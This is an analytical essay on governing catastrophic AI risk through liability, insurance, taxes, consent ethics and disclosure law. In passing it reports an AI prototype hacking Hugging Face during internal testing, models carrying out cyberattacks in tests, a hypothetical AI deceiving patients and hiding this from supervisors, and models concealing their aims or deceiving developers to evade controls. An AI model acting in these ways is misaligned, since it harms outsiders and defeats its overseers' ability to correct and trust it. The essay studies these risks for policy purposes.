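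For catastrophic risks, the legal benefit is also too small. If the hypothetical lab worth $800 billion halved its 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage, its own expected loss would fall by $4 billion, while the world's would fall by $25 billion. Openness that led to safer models could therefore be well worth it for the public without being profitable for the lab.

Kierans and colleagues propose capping the liability of AI labs that earn a safety certificate. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which Trout (2024) also uses as a model for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. A cap would give labs an immediate reward for opening their records, at the expense of any victims whose losses exceeded it.

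## Can AI companies be made to pay for the risk?

A cap on liability helps a lab only if the lab would otherwise have to pay, and in the United States it is unclear when a lab would have to. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that courts have set few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful their developers must be.

### What an injured outsider must prove

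Tort law covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car accidents to medical malpractice. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* says that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. To win a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

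Hugging Face could easily prove some of this from OpenAI's own account of the attack. But as far as outsiders know, Hugging Face mostly lost staff time and money. Negligence law protects people against purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, so a court might decide that OpenAI had no duty to prevent them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer could not recover the money from anyone.

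In a product-liability case, the victim has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but for some defects doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a federal court in Florida allowed such a claim against a chatbot's developer. The parties later settled. But no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, such a claim would probably not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI never sold or released the prototype that did most of the damage.

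Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, noted that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. In the same article, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, of the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent did something that would be criminal for a person. California, however, does not let defendants argue that an AI system acted autonomously.

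Under strict liability, people and companies must pay for harm they cause even if they were not careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thought courts were unlikely to extend it to AI if they saw the technology as socially useful.

European victims will soon be able to claim compensation more easily. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that the product was defective and harmed them, but a court can presume either point if it seems likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have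 made it easier to prove an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

Labs can also try to pass liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine whether the lab or its customer bears a loss, but it can't remove the rights of people who never signed it.

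### Bills to widen or limit liability

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that didn't. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in 2026, according to Pluribus News.

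Illinois also considered limiting liability. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Victims could not sue such a developer for harm caused by carelessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports.

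The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, and members of both parties in Congress want to make lawsuits easier. The AI LEAD Act would let victims bring product-liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, fits the Hugging Face attack more closely. It would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had no reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability at the time of the attack, so a court would only have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable.

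Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it is meant to help third parties sue. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but these are the cases in which a lab is least able to pay. All of these are still proposals. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing more, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

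### Negligence or strict liability?

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for strict liability because even a careful lab creates risk. Suppose a lab has taken every established precaution and a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion of damage remains. Under negligence, the lab can ignore this risk. Under strict liability, its expected liability is $100 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much looking for new precautions. These matter a great deal for AI because nobody knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. Strict liability also saves courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in an unfamiliar field.

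Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived, and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Ramakrishnan has since developed the case for negligence, arguing in part that it can account for benefits a lab can't charge for. For example, a model that finds software flaws might earn its lab $50 million, save outsiders $300 million and help criminals do $100 million of damage. Under strict liability, the lab would lose $50 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though outsiders as a group would be $200 million better off with it. Under negligence, the lab would owe nothing if it released the model with sensible safeguards, because doing so would be reasonable.

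Weil proposes paying for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. With a $300 million subsidy, the lab would release the model and still have a reason to reduce the damage. This arrangement is better if the government can measure the benefits, but the dispute over how many of Glasswing's reported flaws have been fixed suggests that it often can't.

Ramakrishnan also proposes changes to negligence law. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from its behaviour alone that the developer was careless, much as it might if a self-driving car ran a red light. Developers would also have a duty to prevent their models from causing financial or emotional harm through acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. These changes would give Hugging Face a much stronger claim, and the claim would cover internal tests. But neither negligence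 nor strict liability can make a lab pay more than it has.

### Charging for the near miss

To get around that limit, Weil proposes that when an AI system does a small amount of harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' own losses, for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial lies to them, pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is

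0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each patient receives another $20 million.

A lab decides whether to use a model before it knows whether there will be a near miss. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil therefore described spreading the whole expected cost of catastrophe across the smaller cases that courts can handle. The rarer those cases are, the larger the damages in each have to be.

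The invented lab from earlier is worth $800 billion, expects to gain $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Ordinary lawsuits leave $42 billion of that expected damage unpaid. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model first causes a small accident that exposes the danger, and the lab then withdraws it. The punitive damages that would cover the gap are

$42 billion / 10% = $420 billion.

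The lab's expected result becomes

$20 billion − $8 billion − $42 billion = −$30 billion,

which is what the world expects to lose if the model brings no other benefits. The lab now turns the bet down. In fact, any award above $120 billion would have been enough to stop it. But if the chance of a small accident were 5%, covering the gap would take $840 billion, which is more than the lab is worth.

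American law is an obstacle to such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change that requirement. The constitutional limit on the size of awards is harder to change. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and in the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Jurors would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Weil points out that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, and that large errors by juries are tolerable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the awards to be so unpredictable that labs may consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures.

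A lab might also prevent the near miss without preventing the catastrophe. After the drug-trial case, it could bar its models from recruiting patients, which would end the lawsuits but leave the models as deceptive as before. Weil concedes that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it. He would set the highest damages for accidents when the precautions against them would also make a catastrophe less likely. That helps when different accidents call for different precautions, but less so when a narrow fix and a thorough one would both prevent the same accident, because the lab can still choose the cheaper one. He also accepts that the scheme works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings, as would be the case if a model hid its aims until it could achieve them.

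Large awards would also give labs a reason to hide accidents, or not to look for them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on liability, since the public depends on the labs to discover the risks. Under Weil's rule, OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face might have been the main evidence in a case worth billions. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately, Eastland reported, but did not say what would happen if they didn't. A duty to report works only if someone outside the lab can discover what it didn't report. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that labs are investigating the risks properly.

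### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Each plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million.

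Trout would apply much of this to events that cause, or could easily have caused, an AI catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it was careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap well above what the developer could pay would cost victims little, and that raising it beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers much more careful. Compulsory insurance would also restrain the most optimistic labs, because they would have to pay a premium now for a disaster they don't expect.

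Nuclear insurers inspect plants and recommend improvements. The operators also inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives. But American utilities were mostly local monopolies at the time, and lost nothing when a neighbour ran a better plant. Competing AI labs would have more reason to keep their methods secret, and to go easy on a shared inspector so that it would go easy on them.

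Weil wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody can yet write rules that would prevent them. He therefore rejects the nuclear model, in which a government caps liability and relies on regulation to prevent accidents. A government can do this for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe. For the hypothetical AI lab, a $200 billion cap would reduce the remaining deterrence, since the lab could otherwise lose up to $800 billion.

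### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its accidents. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting the companies they cover, charging more for greater risks and refusing to cover the worst. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when it covers rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose products injure them, but they have less reason to care about injuries to strangers. Insurance is less effective at reducing harm when insurers underprice risks to win business, or encourage companies to meet safety requirements only on paper and conceal information.

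Most AI catastrophes would be uninsured today. Existing policies probably cover many small AI accidents, although more insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Trout considers it nearly certain that policies exclude large accidents involving warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or failures of critical infrastructure. No company seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the usual limit for a policy at about $10 billion.

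Twenty billion dollars would add only 2.5% to what victims could recover from a lab worth $800 billion. It would also give the insurer a limit on its losses much like the lab's own. For a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the insurer's expected loss is

1% × $20 billion = $200 million,

while the world's is $50 billion. A premium based on that loss would barely affect a lab that expected to gain $20 billion. Trout likewise concludes that extra money for victims is not the main benefit of insuring the largest labs. Insurers could do more by correcting overconfidence and paying for safety research that no single lab wants to fund. Measures against insurable disasters might also reduce the chance of worse ones.

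Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the labs own together. Labs could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the study. The proposal depends on the insurer being willing to refuse cover, because a refusal is much more likely than the premium to stop a dangerous project. An insurer with that power would in effect be a licensing authority, and if the labs owned it, they would be deciding whether to license their own projects.

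### Making labs pay for one another

In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared residual liability for frontier AI, under which the other labs pay the damages that the responsible lab cannot. This resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance, but would not necessarily have as low a cap. Suppose five labs are each worth $800 billion and one causes $5 trillion of damage. If all five had to pay everything they owned, the victims would recover $4 trillion, or 80 cents for each dollar lost, instead of the 16 cents they could recover from the responsible lab alone.

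The lab that causes a disaster is no better off than before, since it still loses everything before the others pay. But the others now have a reason to worry about it, so they might share safety research, demand inspections or warn the government about a reckless rival. A lab that expects to pay for a competitor's disaster also has less to gain from a race that makes one more likely.

The 80 cents is optimistic, because every lab's value would probably collapse after an AI disaster, just when the victims needed the money. The rule also makes careful labs pay for careless ones, and established labs could use it as an excuse to keep new competitors out. If disclosing one lab's accident could cost all five money, they would all have a reason to keep it quiet. Rewards for whistleblowers and inspectors from outside the industry would reduce that danger.

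### What could a tax measure?

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share out its gains and costs, and to pay for regulators. A tax can serve the last two purposes even if nobody knows how large the risk is. It would also be comparatively easy to pass in the United States, where the Senate can approve tax bills by a simple majority but often needs 60 votes for other bills.

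Governments can measure a lab's profits, revenue, electricity use and computing power. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. This tax would give the public part of the profits but do little to make the models safer, and it would give the government a financial interest in the labs' success.

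None of these quantities measures catastrophic risk. Suppose two labs use the same computing power to train a model, and one of them also spends $500 million on keeping it contained. Both would pay the same tax on computing. The tax might lead both to train smaller models, but it wouldn't reward the extra care. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for extra cover. The fees depended on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller reactor. Weil prefers liability for a related reason. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to global warming, which makes it easy to tax, but nobody can say in advance how much danger one decision by a lab adds. A tax on computing could also push training abroad.

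Trout instead proposes compulsory government insurance, with a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk. This is a Pigouvian tax on risk itself. Labs would pay it before training, so it would cover even models they never release. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the labs, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents also predict one another's answers, and they earn more if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty each respondent's best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. A lab's answers might not count towards its own fee.

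The fees would then help pay for safety research. Labs would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more backers. Under the formula Trout suggests, a project that received $1 million from each of three labs would end up with

(√1 + √1 + √1)² = $9 million,

while one that received $3 million from a single lab would get nothing extra. This is meant to direct money to research that helps the whole industry.

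The survey can reward experts for honesty but not for accuracy, so the fee will be too low if they all overlook the same danger. But unlike a tax on actual damage, the fee works whatever the developer believes about the risk.

### Payment before the event

If AI killed everyone, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Governments couldn't pay either, as Trout acknowledges, so the insurance scheme would not actually insure against extinction. Any deterrent has to come from money that labs pay, or expect to pay, while people are still alive. That could be a premium, a fee, damages for a near miss, or the forfeitable deposit that Tan proposed.

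Even then, a lab may not be able to pay the full price. By Jones's method, a 1% risk of extinction costs Americans alone $34 trillion, more than 40 times the value of the hypothetical lab. A fee that large would amount to a ban. If the risk were one ten-thousandth as large, the fee would be $3.4 billion, and a lab that expected to gain $20 billion would pay it and go ahead. The American public would then have received the full price of its risk, but people who would have refused to accept the risk for money would still be exposed to it.

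## Can people consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

Häggström illustrates the need for permission with a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström takes it for granted that any sane passenger would say no. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by about 146 days.

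Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Both hope for a good result and risk a far worse one. But nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the possible benefit and harm are both much larger, and Altman hasn't asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be even more careful than the driver.

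The failure to ask clearly applies to AI, but it's less clear that the other two differences do. The unknown probability may turn out to be below 1%, and AI might offer people much more than five saved minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the bridge, the jump might be worth the risk, though the driver should still ask.

Unlike the eight billion people facing an AI catastrophe, the passengers also chose to get into the taxi, can get out before the jump, and are few enough for each to answer individually.

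### One refusal is enough

In medicine, informed consent is permission from a patient who knows the risks, understands them and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that this gives a patient with no medical training a veto, even against many expert physicians. A patient can turn down an operation that would save their life. Permission doesn't count if the doctor got it by deception or pressure.

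Informed consent works in medicine because the patient bears most of the risk. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medical practice typically involves one patient at a time.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes what would happen if everyone had a veto over every risk. One resident could stop another from driving through town, and the driver could stop the first from heating a house with coal. The result would be a "society of stalemates". A worldwide project would fail even with almost universal support. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be

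(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) = 0.03%.

Without a veto, some people have to bear a risk they have refused. Hansson, quoted by Häggström, thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts the dilemma and concludes that the medical rule doesn't suit engineering projects that affect a whole society.

Hansson objects to borrowing the rule mainly because it lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal. The public might prefer a slower timetable or a less powerful model, but it can choose those only if it takes part before the lab settles its plans.

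### The case of geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström considers it perhaps the closest comparison in the literature to deploying superhuman AI, because it could affect virtually everyone. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.

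Wong finds in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that this ideal is very hard to meet. Researchers can't ask everyone, including people who don't exist yet, and can't expect everyone to agree. Scientists can't fully inform the public about effects they don't understand themselves, and it is unclear how agreement can be voluntary if nobody can opt out. All of these problems also apply to AI.

Wong also reports an argument that permission is needed from the research stage onwards, because research creates interests and institutions that push for deployment. AI labs, for example, find it harder to stop once they have spent money on research.

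If nobody can ask everyone, perhaps some weaker kind of consent would do.

### Using AI, or saying nothing

Using AI doesn't amount to consenting to its risks, although some people argue that it does. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but many users know little about the risks, and some use AI only because they would fall behind at work without it. Using a chatbot to check spelling also doesn't mean agreeing to the creation of a machine that outthinks all of humanity.

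Even a well-informed user can accept the risk only for themselves, and buying the product does not show that they accept it. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, households buy the product even if they foresee its external harm.

Silence is no better as evidence of consent. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections, silence can count as agreement only if people heard the question, could object without much trouble and expected an objection to matter. Hugging Face didn't object to OpenAI's hacking test because it didn't know about the test. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who object to AI have no way to leave at all, because the risk falls on everyone.

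A subtler argument infers consent from other risks that people accept. If they drive, perhaps they would also accept AI that was no more dangerous than driving. This is close to Starr's method, and Wong doubts its assumptions. The method assumes that very different dangers can be compared on an objective scale, and that people's values stay the same over time and are the same in shopping as in politics. It also lets the experts who make the comparison decide for everyone else. With AI, even the experts would have no reliable probability of catastrophe to compare.

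### What a reasonable person would accept

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who needs urgent surgery because the patient would presumably agree. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Bostrom makes the best case for applying it to AI by comparing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. If launching superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy, a reasonable person might well agree to it.

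But a surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake, and Bostrom's own comparison helps explain why. He notes that the right choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they value later years of life, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. The surgeon may know about other surgeons, but only the patient can say how much risk they would accept and how much they value those later years.

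Reasonable people also disagree about how to choose. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone still greatly raises life expectancy. Someone who wants the longest expected life would accept it, but someone who wants above all to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe would refuse even a 0.1% chance. Hansson points out that people can't all be expected to adopt the same rule for decisions under risk. If a philosopher assumes a rule for them, that rule determines the answer and the imagined agreement adds nothing.

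Wong describes a similar objection. Nobody has actually agreed, so hypothetical consent has to get its authority from the values behind it, such as fairness or longer lives. Someone who thinks those values justify a launch can defend it by appealing to them directly, without claiming that the public consented.

### Authorisation by a majority

Collective authorisation means approving a shared risk through a legitimate public decision instead of getting each person's consent. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In the reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. If two-thirds of the world agreed, about 2.7 billion people would not have agreed. A vote may entitle a government to go ahead despite their objections, but it doesn't mean they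 have consented.

Wong cites a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This is the most promising substitute for individual consent, because it doesn't assume that everyone has agreed. But it leaves open which risks a majority may impose without violating anyone's rights.

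### A right not to be put at risk

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car. Setting a higher threshold requires a justification, and Nozick saw no way to give one within a tradition that regards stealing even a penny as a violation.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid paralysis. A society could set a limit anyway, or it could allow people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. The article finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right is untenable without a good account of where the limit lies.

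AI avoids part of this problem, because ordinary life could continue if a handful of labs were forbidden to impose a risk of extinction, whereas it would stop if nobody could impose any risk on anybody. Any plausible limit on risk would also forbid a company to impose a 10% chance of death on strangers. But the limit can't be zero because, as Häggström notes, even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. In 1914, for example, a wrong turn in Sarajevo contributed to the start of the First World War.

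Nozick's problem returns when the risk is small. If the limit is one in a million, each person's chance of death is the same whether a danger threatens that person alone or all of humanity, so a right held by individuals gives no extra weight to extinction. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) tries to account for the rights of both the people exposed and the people who want to act. For AI, that would mean weighing a lab's freedom to do business against other people's lives.

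The philosopher Endörfer expects compensation to play an immensely important part in any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and simply allowing them. But it helps less with AI risk than with cars, because no one would be left to compensate after human extinction.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person separately, without adding up everyone's gains and losses. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether they should judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them.

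Suppose a vaccine spares a million people a week of illness but kills one of them, and nobody can predict which one. Beforehand, everyone has good reason to take it, since a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens the expected life of a person with 40 years left by about 20 minutes. Afterwards, one person has lost 40 years so that the others could avoid a week of illness. Judging risks by their outcomes therefore seems to rule out many valuable activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* treats this as a serious problem but still defends judging by outcomes as an option.

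Judging an AI launch beforehand can justify it even if it shortens most people's expected lives. In the earlier example of a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone, a person with 10 years left gains 11 expected years and a person with 60 years left loses 4. A contractualist who goes by the largest individual complaint would launch even if the young outnumbered the old by a hundred to one, because the older person loses more from a refusal than the younger one loses from a launch. The contractualist can avoid this result by holding that people have a stronger complaint against a lab that kills them than against one that fails to save them from old age.

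Judging by the outcome is also harder when everyone shares the same risk. If eight billion people each faced a separate 1% risk of death, about 80 million would almost certainly die, and each of them would have a complaint. But if everyone faced the same 1% risk from a single event, there would be a 99% chance that nobody dies. The contractualist could give full weight to a complaint that will probably never arise, but that would rule out nearly everything people do. Discounting the complaint by its probability is close to judging the risk beforehand.

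### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes a different test, in which people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Other considerations can override this right, but a larger total benefit is not enough. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Releasing the gas would cause 10 expected deaths and sending the repairman would cause 0.9, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him.

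A rule allowing only risks that directly benefit the person who bears them would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey, but the pedestrian may drive on another day, and both may be better off in a town where people can drive. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, including risks of different kinds, as long as the exchange is fair. Without that condition, one class could end up doing all the dangerous work for a tiny share of the benefits. A risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person in it.

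Frontier AI doesn't yet meet that standard. A few labs endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk in return, and the labs' owners and staff stand to receive a large share of the profits. The labs could come closer if, for instance, AI produced life-saving treatments and people in poor countries could get them. They would still have to show each person why the bargain was good for that person. Drivers and pedestrians can exchange risks over a lifetime, but extinction would end the exchange before most people had received their share of the benefits.

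### Who answers for those who can't?

Parents usually decide about medical treatment for young children, and should decide in the child's interest. With AI, the parent's interests may conflict with the child's. A sick parent might benefit from an early launch that would not be worth the risk for a healthy child.

In *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies*, a study of health experts in Tanzania, Bangladesh and Germany, the experts suggested that people who speak for a group should have no personal stake in the experiment, should consult the population and expert advisers before deciding, and should preferably decide as a committee. AI lab executives would not meet the first condition, because they have a financial stake in the outcome.

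Future people are harder to represent. If AI kills everyone, they will never exist, so none of them will have lost a life or had a right violated. Someone who cares about them has to argue that their existence would be valuable, or appoint a trustee to argue it. The number of possible future people could outweigh every other consideration. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth, which would make a one-in-a-million risk of extinction equivalent to an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström nevertheless considers this argument an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

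Adults in countries without a frontier lab can speak for themselves but have little say over what the labs do. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris's complaint that six people were deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Sidley wanted a public vote but had no idea what question to put on the ballot. South Africans can't vote for the American politicians who regulate most of the leading labs. Their own government could represent them in treaty negotiations if the countries with labs agreed to hold them.

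### Conditions for an informed public choice

There is little sign that labs have tried to find out what risk the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one of the companies it assessed had asked the public. Ziosi and colleagues list defining acceptable risk as an open problem and say that affected members of the public should be among those who work on it.

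For the public to make an informed choice, labs have to tell people what they plan to build, what could go wrong and how likely their own staff think it is. Van de Poel (2015) warns in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that the information a rational person would need sometimes doesn't exist. When it doesn't, labs should say so, because people can still decide whether to accept a risk if they know its size is unknown, but not if they have been told it is small.

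People also have to understand the danger, and many residents of West, Texas, did not understand theirs. Voters need to know that AI could kill them and what they might gain in return, but they don't need to know how a model works, just as patients don't need to know how to operate.

The public must then be able to refuse. Van de Poel's conditions for experimenting on society include letting people withdraw. Since no individual can withdraw from a worldwide risk, the public as a whole would need the power to stop the project. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed most of the responsibility on developers, governments and other rule-makers. The study found that the standards, enforcement and liability that protect the public in other dangerous industries were new or missing for AI, which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse.

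Being informed and being able to refuse can also conflict. Van de Poel describes David Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching for harm and remaining willing to stop. For AI, the public would have to decide again whenever a lab wanted to go well beyond what people had already approved. Like damages for near misses, this approach depends on small accidents happening before large ones.

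Finally, some institution must have the right to decide for people who can't. Van de Poel requires approval by a democratically legitimate body, but also wants extra protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, so that a majority can't sacrifice a minority. For a worldwide risk, the body would also have to represent people in every country and be able to enforce a refusal. The United Nations General Assembly represents nearly every country but can't order a lab to stop. The American government could stop most of the leading labs but represents only about 4% of the people at risk.

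## What is the public told about the risk?

Labs know things about their models that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaves with its safeguards off. They could publish this information, and a law could require them to. But nobody, including the labs, knows whether a model much stronger than today's would stay under human control, and finding out takes research, not just disclosure.

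### What labs publish and what they keep

When a lab launches a model, it usually publishes a model report, often called a system card, with selected test results. Labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they promise to do if their models become dangerous. Some add risk reports, in which they argue that their existing models are safe enough to keep using.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers both released and unreleased models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report that staff "heavily used" an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and produce training data. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" in February to "low". It cited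 a series of cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests. Readers could see that Anthropic thought the risk had grown, but they couldn't compare either rating with the numerical limits that regulators set for reactors and factories.

Anthropic keeps much else private. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

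The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. The index also covers topics such as training data and energy use, and a company could do well on those while revealing little about whether its models can escape.

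### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

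Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law exempts these documents from public-records requests, so Californians can't request them as they can a chemical plant's records. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not when they do so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

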